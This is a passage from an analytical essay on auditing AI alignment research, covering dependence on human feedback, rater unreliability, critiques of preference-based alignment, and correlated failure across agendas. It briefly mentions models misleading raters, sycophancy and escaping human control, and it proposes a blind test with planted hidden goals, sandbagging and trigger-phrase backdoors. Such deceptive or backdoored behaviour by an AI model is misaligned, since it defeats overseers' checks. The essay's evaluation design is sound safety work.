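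The study's text gives overall agreement as around 85 per cent, but the plain average of the 15 rows is 70 per cent. The coders discussed some disagreements and left others unresolved. The study's charts pool all coders' answers, and the percentages in its text probably do the same. If so, both coders must have found no definition of values in at least 67 per cent of papers, given their 75 per cent agreement on that question. Both must also have chosen preferences for at least 75 per cent and utility maximisation for at least 79 per cent. The three main findings therefore hold up fairly well despite the low kappas, but the figure of 53 per cent for static values means little because coders agreed on only half of the papers for that question.

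A separate problem is that the figures for raters conflict. Smart and colleagues write that 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of raters, and that 77 per cent of the papers with human raters did not. These can't both be counts of papers, because 29 would then be the remaining 23 per cent, which implies a total of about 126 papers rather than 94.

### A sample that could describe the field

The larger limitation is how Smart and colleagues chose the papers. The four starting works helped establish preference-based alignment, so papers that cite them and discuss value alignment are likely to use preferences. Smart and colleagues say the 87 per cent for utility maximisation is unsurprising, because it is an inherent part of training with a reward model. An interpretability paper or a proof about idealised agents would rarely have qualified. The results describe an influential literature up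 to 2024 but can't show how much of the whole field depends on human feedback.

A paper that uses preferences may not get them from people. Smart and colleagues describe a trend towards "alignment without humans", in which researchers replace human raters with language models or simulated people because they consider humans unreliable, slow or expensive. The 82 per cent therefore includes papers whose preferences come from quite different sources.

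A better sample would start from a list of the field's work that nobody had selected by method. The Shallow Review's 700 to 800 items are a reasonable start, though an auditor should add work from companies and academic groups that the review missed. Drawing five items at random from each of its roughly 70 agendas would give up to 350 items and ensure that small agendas appear. Each agenda's result could then be weighted by its papers, people or money. If two coders each spent half an hour on every item, they would need up to 350 hours in total. They would have to record who judged, what they judged and at which step, since a yes-or-no question about human feedback would hide the differences between the methods above.

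The auditor could also mark which sampled items cite the four starting works. Comparing those with the rest would show how much the citation rule had raised the apparent dependence on preferences.

### Why raters get things wrong

In 2023, Casper and colleagues divided the problems of human feedback into tractable ones, such as carelessness, which better practice could address, and fundamental ones, which would require a different method. Two of the fundamental problems were that people can't evaluate difficult work well and that a model can mislead them. In one experiment they cite, people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. Because developers train the reward model on human approval, a system can score well by seeming right.

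Raters also disagree with each other and with researchers. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63 to 77 per cent. A single reward model treats this disagreement as noise, so it favours the majority's preferences.

Even the choice between asking raters to score answers and asking them to compare answers can distort the result. Suppose one kind of answer is worth 1, and raters always score it 1. Another kind is worth 10, but raters recognise its value only 40 per cent of the time and otherwise score it 0. The second kind would average 4, yet in direct comparisons raters would prefer the first kind 60 per cent of the time.

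Newer studies compare raters with models on the same questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested raters recruited from an online platform on knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and deception. The raters' majority answer was right 49.9 per cent of the time, compared with 68.9 per cent for GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The raters were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of items.

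Shi and colleagues found a narrower gap on 3,957 safety-related items, for which they collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters. Unaided committees of three people were right on 62.5 per cent of items and the model Claude Sonnet on 65.3 per cent. The people were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7 per cent of all items, so someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have been right on 78.0 per cent. None of the methods that Shi and colleagues tried for choosing between the two consistently came close to this.

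Giving raters help from a model made them less useful as a check on it. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, committees were right 36.7 per cent of the time without help, but only 20.6 per cent after seeing up to three candidate answers from Sonnet. Their accuracy rose on questions that Sonnet got right, so overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5 to 61.7 per cent. An auditor who saw only the overall figures would miss that the human judgement had become less independent. The form of help also matters, as *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that fact-checkers relied too much on a model's explanations, confidence and labels, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence.

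These studies don't measure how reliable people are in general. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, and their raters were paid online workers rather than specialists. They measured those raters against reference answers backed by experts or curated answer keys, so the evidence that human judgement fails depends on more careful human judgement.

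### The case against preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a different objection, which would apply even if raters never made a factual mistake. They call the usual approach preferentist and attribute four claims to it, most versions of which include at least two:

- People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, which a single numerical score can represent.
- A rational agent maximises its expected score, so AI systems should too.
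- An AI system is aligned with one person if it satisfies that person's preferences.
- It is aligned with many people if it satisfies their combined preferences.

Against the first claim, they argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and sometimes can't rank two options. A single score loses this information. Against the second, they argue that an agent can be rational without ranking everything on one scale, and that the theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that an AI system that only imitates people will copy their inconsistent choices instead of serving their interests. For example, someone might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea.

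The objection to the third claim is that preferences change, sometimes because a person has adapted to oppressive or addictive surroundings. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that interaction with an AI system helps form preferences. A user's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence of alignment, because the system may have changed what the user wanted rather than respected it.

For the fourth claim, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a form of discrimination that most raters fail to notice. Counting every rating equally would then build that failure into the model. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) agrees that training on human feedback averages away contested judgements, and adds that it frequently makes models sycophantic.

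Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' critique is more moderate than its title suggests. They accept reward learning for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade one value against another. They also observe that raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or true, so ratings are evidence about a standard more often than about what raters personally want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would explicitly align an AI system with standards that suit its role and are agreed on by the people it affects.

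Replacing human preferences with negotiated standards would be a real change of aim, but an agenda would still depend on human judgement, because people would have to negotiate the standards and decide whether a system had met them. An auditor who coded only "uses human preferences" would record a large difference between the two approaches, while one who coded "relies on human judgement" would record none.

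### Replies, and what an audit should record

*The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment* (Pattison, 2025) defends preference-based methods by comparing them with non-ideal theory in political philosophy, which holds that people can reduce injustice without first describing a perfectly just society. Likewise, developers can compare outputs, reduce evident harms and revise their models repeatedly without a complete theory of value. In the abstract of a later journal article, Pattison argues that the lack of fixed principles is therefore a strength.

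This is a good answer to the complaint that researchers haven't defined values. It is less convincing as an answer to the problem of misled raters, because people can keep revising a model only in response to harms they notice.

A second reply is that some human judgement is unavoidable. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, in a post based on work at Google DeepMind, described people as "definitionally accurate" about human values. A commenter objected that people answer differently in different contexts and sometimes disagree with their own answers on reflection. Bridgers replied that raters can be wrong about their values in practice, especially under time pressure. But if nobody would endorse an AI system's action even under the best conditions for thinking about it, the action isn't in line with human values, so someone has to consult people at some point.

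That seems right for questions of value, but it doesn't extend to questions of fact, since a summary that leaves out a critical error is wrong however many raters approve of it. Bridgers also suggests going well beyond snap preferences. For example, selected people could deliberate over a series of questions, an AI system could draft principles from their answers, and the same people could then criticise the draft.

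For each agenda, an audit of human judgement should record at least who judges, whether they judge facts or values, what form the judgement takes, and at which step it enters. It should also record whether any later check relies on different people or on no people at all.

In the invented portfolio, A and C rely on people's judgements of what a model has written. B relies on written principles, D on the meanings attached to patterns in a network, E on definitions of bad behaviour, and F on the choice of axioms. Coding these as five types gives shares of 0.45, 0.20, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 and an effective number of 3.4, whereas coding them all as "human judgement" gives an effective number of 1. The finer coding separates agendas in which a persuasive falsehood could directly mislead the people judging from those in which a badly chosen definition is the more likely mistake.

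## Testing whether agendas would fail together

A small probability model shows how much high exposure to one assumption can cost.

Suppose each of the six agendas in the invented portfolio has a 20 per cent chance of success, and one success is enough. If the agendas succeed or fail independently, all six fail with probability 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 74 per cent.

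Now suppose A to E all depend on one assumption, such as the language-model paradigm, which has a 60 per cent chance of being true. If it is false, all five fail. For each to keep an overall chance of 20 per cent, its chance of success if the assumption is true must be 0.20/0.60 = 1/3. The probability that all five fail is then

0.4 + 0.6 × (2/3)⁵ = 0.48

F doesn't depend on the assumption and fails with probability 0.8, so all six fail with probability 0.48 × 0.8 = 0.38. The chance of at least one success is now 62 per cent, although no agenda's own chance of success has fallen.

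Adding agendas that depend on the same assumption shrinks only the second term of the sum. However many are added, the chance of total failure stays above 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the chance of success stays below 68 per cent. One more such agenda raises the chance of success from 62 to 64 per cent, whereas one more independent agenda with the same 20 per cent chance of working raises it to 69 per cent.

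| Chance that the assumption is true | Chance of success for each of A to E if it is true | Chance that at least one of the six succeeds | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 74% | 100% |
| 80% | 25% | 69% | 84% |
| 60% | 33% | 62% | 68% |
| 40% | 50% | 51% | 52% |
| 20% | 100% | 36% | 36% |

In the last row, A to E succeed or fail together every time, so pursuing all five gives no better chance of a success than pursuing one. In the 60 per cent row, the six agendas give the same chance of at least one success as 4.3 independent agendas would, because 1 − 0.8^4.3 = 0.62.

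The model's probabilities are invented and don't account for each agenda's funding or staff. Both success and the effect of the assumption are all or nothing. The model also leaves out the ways real agendas help one another, for instance when developers use interpretability to check the results of training on human feedback. The most doubtful simplification may be that one success is enough, since people would have to recognise which agenda had succeeded and developers would have to use it.

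### Programs written independently

Software engineers have tested for joint failure directly. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority output. This protects against mistakes only if the versions rarely fail on the same input.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decided from radar data whether a simplified anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million further tests and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

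Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to only about 127 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Using programs from two universities didn't help, because every shared fault Knight and Leveson found in a preliminary analysis had occurred in programs from both.

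About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, some students forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. However, programs with the same mistake didn't always fail on the same tests. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, but this made more than one program fail on the same test only eight times. An assumption audit would record that two agendas share a premise, but not how often the premise makes both fail.

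Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing it. They had originally concluded only that the versions did not fail independently on this problem, so such systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They had 23 language models, run through five coding tools, each write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 programs failed on the same test in 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Most of the shared failures came from one geometrical error, in which programs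 drew the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The error appeared across tools and languages. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages for which the researchers could calculate a correlation, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Redundancy still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three that voted. This somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because one bad program accounted for more than half of all single-program failures, and two better programs could outvote it. At the 95th percentile, where the shared error dominated, failures fell only from 429 to 419.

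Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used a broader set of 224 programming problems and twelve models. Letting five programs vote raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88 to 91 per cent. That was 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and the figure fell below 30 per cent when all the programs came from the same model. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt, so varying only the language and prompt, which are the easiest things to change, seems to give little protection against shared failures.

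### Why independent work fails together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how people can work separately and still fail together. Let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs,

chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

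The first term is the prediction under independence. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. If some inputs are harder than others, programs chosen at random will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the programs are good and nobody copied anyone else.

The same formula applies to the six agendas if we replace inputs with possible states of the world. Each agenda from A to E fails with probability 2/3 if the shared assumption is true and 1 if it is false. Averaged over these two cases, the failure probability is 0.8, with a variance of 0.027, so any two of these agendas both fail with probability 0.8² + 0.027 = 0.667.

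Small differences in difficulty between inputs can have large effects when many versions vote. Eckhardt and Lee made up a distribution in which the average program fails on one input in 5,000 and no input makes more than 10 per cent of programs fail. Five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion if failures were independent, but with this distribution it takes seventeen. In another of their examples, a few inputs make at least half of all programs fail, and voting can never lower the failure rate below five in a million, a floor that corresponds to the 68 per cent ceiling.

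### Climate models and replication

Climate scientists often average the projections of many models in the hope that their errors will cancel out. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, asked how many separate models a collection of 24 really contained. They compared each model's simulation of the climate from 1979 to 1999 with observations, for 35 quantities such as precipitation and air temperature, and mapped where it was too high or too low. They then calculated the correlations between the models' error maps and the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of the resulting matrix:

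effective number = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If the errors of two models have a correlation of 0.5, their correlation matrix has eigenvalues of 1.5 and 0.5, so the effective number of models is 4/2.5 = 1.6. This effective number is the Vendi score of order 2, calculated from correlations between errors instead of similarities between descriptions.

Pennell and Reichler removed the collection's shared error pattern from each map before calculating the correlations. By this method, the 24 models were equivalent to about 7.5 independent models in the northern hemisphere, and a second method gave about 9. Estimates for individual quantities ranged from roughly 3 to 15. When the shared pattern was left in, the first method gave only 3 to 4.

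The right figure depends on the question. Removing the common pattern helps to show which models are unusually close to each other. But someone who fears that the whole collection is wrong should leave it in, because averaging can't remove an error that every model makes. The same applies to alignment agendas, because subtracting the errors they all share would make them look diverse and hide the risk that they fail together.

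Shared ancestry explains some of the similarity. The nine pairs of models with the most strongly correlated errors came from the same research centre or shared computer code. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, grouped models by their simulated temperature or precipitation, and the groups reflected shared institutions, shared atmospheric components and successive versions of one model. This suggests that a record of shared parts can predict shared behaviour, which is encouraging for anyone who compares agendas by their research materials. But Pennell and Reichler also found similarities across the whole collection, not only among models from the same centre, and a list of parts might not reveal those.

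Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, checked published biomedical claims about how drugs affect genes against large automated experiments. Claims from research communities with overlapping authors and similar methods held up less often than claims from more independent teams using more varied methods. This suggests that agreement among several papers is weaker evidence when they share authors or methods. The comparison is observational, so other differences between the communities may explain part of the gap.

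### Correlated errors in language models

Language models now grade answers, judge debates and label data for alignment researchers, so it matters whether different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. The baseline is random choice among the wrong answers, which would produce a match a third of the time on questions with four options. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the possible answers to measure how much more two models agree than their accuracy alone would predict.

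Both measures need a null model, and *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much the choice of null model affects the result. Suppose two models each answer 70 per cent of questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right or both wrong on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of questions. But suppose each model gets 90 per cent right on an easy half of the questions and 50 per cent right on a hard half. Even if their errors are independent within each half, they are both right or both wrong on 66 per cent of all questions. An analyst who knew only their overall accuracy would find eight percentage points of excess agreement, all of it due to the difference in difficulty.

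Jo and colleagues corrected for this with item response theory, a method that test designers use to estimate the ability of each person and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form,

chance that model j answers question i correctly = Φ(aᵢ × θⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability (a different θ from Eckhardt and Lee's), dᵢ sets how easy the question is, aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Jo and colleagues subtracted these expected values from the actual results and looked for correlations in the differences.

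The analysis covered 72 models on 14,042 questions and another 451 models on 11,994 harder ones. The models' results were strongly correlated when the null model left out question difficulty. Adding difficulty to the null model shrank the correlations substantially and made some slightly negative.

This doesn't show that the models were independent, because the estimates of difficulty come from the same models. In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues trained 57 small models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees and tend to behave alike. When the sample contained only forests, they looked uncorrelated, because any question they all got wrong was rated as hard. Their similarity showed only after Jo and colleagues added other kinds of models, some of which got those questions right. Similarity among OpenAI's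 language models likewise showed only after models from other developers were added.

Jo and colleagues can't tell whether the 72 language models are independent or too alike for their similarity to be visible. Some structure remained among the 451 models, which were more varied. They fell into two clusters that corresponded more closely to who had built the models than to which subjects they were good at.

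Null models can also support only limited conclusions. Jo and colleagues prove that, for every possible pattern of joint successes and failures, some null model with enough hidden factors explains the pattern as independence. They therefore advise analysts to use theory to decide what the null model may explain, to try several reasonable ones, and to investigate when the results differ.

### Difficult for whom?

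Eckhardt and Lee treat shared difficulty as the reason for joint failure, whereas Jo and colleagues, in their fuller null model, treat it as an innocent explanation to be set aside. Both approaches are reasonable, but for different purposes.

A funder who wants to know the chance that at least one of the six agendas succeeds should count every joint failure, including those that happen because alignment is very hard. To learn whether another kind of agenda would help, the funder has to separate problems that are hard for any method from problems that are hard only for the present ones. The experiment with random forests suggests that a sample of similar methods isn't enough to tell them apart. If every agenda in the sample studies language models, a weakness they share will look like a difficulty of alignment itself.

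Some evidence already exists on one pair of methods, human judgement and model judgement. Shi and colleagues compared unaided committees with Claude Sonnet and found that both were wrong on 22 per cent of items. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only 13 per cent. Replacing human raters with a model, as agenda B does, therefore provides a less independent check than the two error rates suggest. Some of the excess overlap must come from the difficult questions that Shi and colleagues deliberately chose.

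### A test with planted failures

Whole agendas are much harder to compare in this way because they rarely make predictions about the same thing. An interpretability researcher may report that a network contains a certain pattern, an evaluator that a model deceived a user in 3 per cent of trials, and an agent theorist that a certain kind of agent would resist correction. There is no common list of questions that all three could get right or wrong. The failure that worries people most, a highly capable system escaping human control, hasn't happened and might happen only once, so researchers can't use it to estimate the correlation between the agendas' failures.

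A narrower test is feasible. One team could train some models to have flaws, such as a hidden goal, a tendency to perform badly on purpose, or a phrase that triggers harmful behaviour. Other teams, who don't know which models are flawed or how, would then try to find the flaws by different methods. The test should include models without planted flaws, so that a method can't do well by flagging every model.

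Suppose there are 100 planted flaws, and human raters, an AI grader and an interpretability method each miss 40 of them. If the methods failed independently, each pair would miss 40 × 40/100 = 16 of the same flaws, by the calculation that Nogueira and colleagues use for computer code. The results might be as follows:

| Pair | Joint misses | Flaws found by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Expected under independence | 16 | 84 |
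| Human raters and AI grader | 32 | 68 |
| Human raters and interpretability | 18 | 82 |

Human raters, the AI grader and interpretability each find 60 flaws alone. Adding the AI grader to the human raters finds only 8 more, while adding interpretability finds 22 more. If two methods missed flaws independently, the number missed by both would have a standard deviation of 2.4. The human raters and the AI grader miss far more of the same flaws than chance would explain, while the number missed by both the human raters and interpretability is well within the range of chance.

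The next step is to allow for differences in difficulty. Suppose half of the 100 flaws are subtle, and every method misses 30 of the 50 subtle flaws and 10 of the 50 obvious ones. The expected number of joint misses is then 30 × 30/50 + 10 × 10/50 = 20. The raters and the grader still share 12 more misses than expected, but the raters and the interpretability method now share slightly fewer than expected. The team that plants the flaws should rate their subtlety before anyone tests a method, because calling a flaw subtle on the grounds that most methods missed it would hide the dependence the test is meant to find.

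The test should also include methods from outside the mainstream, even crude ones, for the same reason that Jo and colleagues needed models other than random forests. A simple statistical comparison of a model's weights before and after training might find few flaws but catch some that every sophisticated method misses.

A test that uses planted flaws has limits, because these flaws may be easier to find than natural ones or may carry traces of how they were planted. Methods for preventing flaws would need a different test, in which several teams train models under the same conditions that usually produce a flaw. Neither test could include formal agent theory. If all the test models are language models, the results also can't show what would happen if the language-model paradigm were wrong. The test would still measure dependence between methods within that paradigm, something that comparing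 their names or citations can't do.

### When convergence is justified

Researchers may also converge on a problem because it is the best one to work on. Some alignment researchers see convergence as a good sign, particularly when people reach the same problem from very different starting points. They also argue that the main obstacles become visible only after years of work in one direction, so someone who spreads effort widely for the sake of diversity will produce only shallow agendas.

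The model at the start of the section supports this argument. If the shared assumption has a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that at least one of the six agendas succeeds is 73 per cent, compared with 74 per cent under full independence. Converging on a well-supported assumption therefore reduces the chance of success very little, and much of the disagreement about diversity is about how likely the assumption is.

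Convergence on an approach is some evidence for its main assumption, and stronger evidence if researchers reached the approach independently. Suppose a researcher is twice as likely to settle on an approach if its main assumption is true as if it is false. If the assumption starts at even odds, three researchers who reach the approach independently raise its probability to 8/9 (89 per cent). If two of them followed the first, the probability rises only to 2/3. Researchers who read the same papers and apply to the same funders are somewhere in between. Even researchers who work separately may make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's students worked apart and often arrived at the same wrong answer.

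Suppose a funder can add one agenda to the original six in the model, and the shared assumption has a 60 per cent chance of being true. Another agenda that depends on the assumption and has the usual 20 per cent chance of success would add two percentage points. An independent agenda would add as much with only a 5.5 per cent chance of success. The funder can therefore accept a considerably less promising agenda for the sake of independence, as long as its chance of success doesn't fall below that threshold.

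If F's researchers all moved to work that depends on the assumption, the chance of success could not exceed 60 per cent however much progress they made, because that is the chance that the assumption is true. The portfolio that includes F already has a 62 per cent chance. But if F had only a 2 per cent chance of success instead of 20, the original portfolio would have about a 53 per cent chance, and turning F into a sixth agenda that depends on the assumption would raise it to 55. The argument for concentrating on the favoured approach is therefore strongest where the alternatives are weak or need more people than the field can spare.

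Simulations of research communities also model change over time. Fazelpour and colleagues represent a research strategy as a list of yes-or-no decisions, such as which method or which test to use. In complex problems, unlike simple ones, the value of a decision depends on other decisions, so a community can get stuck on an inferior strategy. Suppose a strategy scores 0.6, changing either of two decisions alone lowers the score to 0.4, and changing both raises it to 1. A team that changes one decision at a time and keeps only improvements will never find the better strategy.

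The simulated teams can make such single changes, copy a more successful neighbour, or ask an AI system for advice. When teams copied each other more often, they improved faster at first but explored less in the long run. When the AI system gave every team the same advice, the advice helped only if the problem divided neatly into parts and teams relied on it moderately. Otherwise the teams converged too early and ended up doing worse. Choosing at random among several good recommendations helped only with problems that divided neatly. Advice fitted to each team's situation was more widely useful.

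These results partly support both sides. Someone who expects very capable AI within a few years has more reason to value fast early progress, and so to accept copying, than someone who expects decades of research. But the simulated teams always have an accurate score for their current strategy, and adopt a neighbour's only if it is better. Alignment researchers have no such score for the systems that matter most. They can copy an approach because it is popular, well funded or successful on today's models, and none of these guarantees that it will work when needed.
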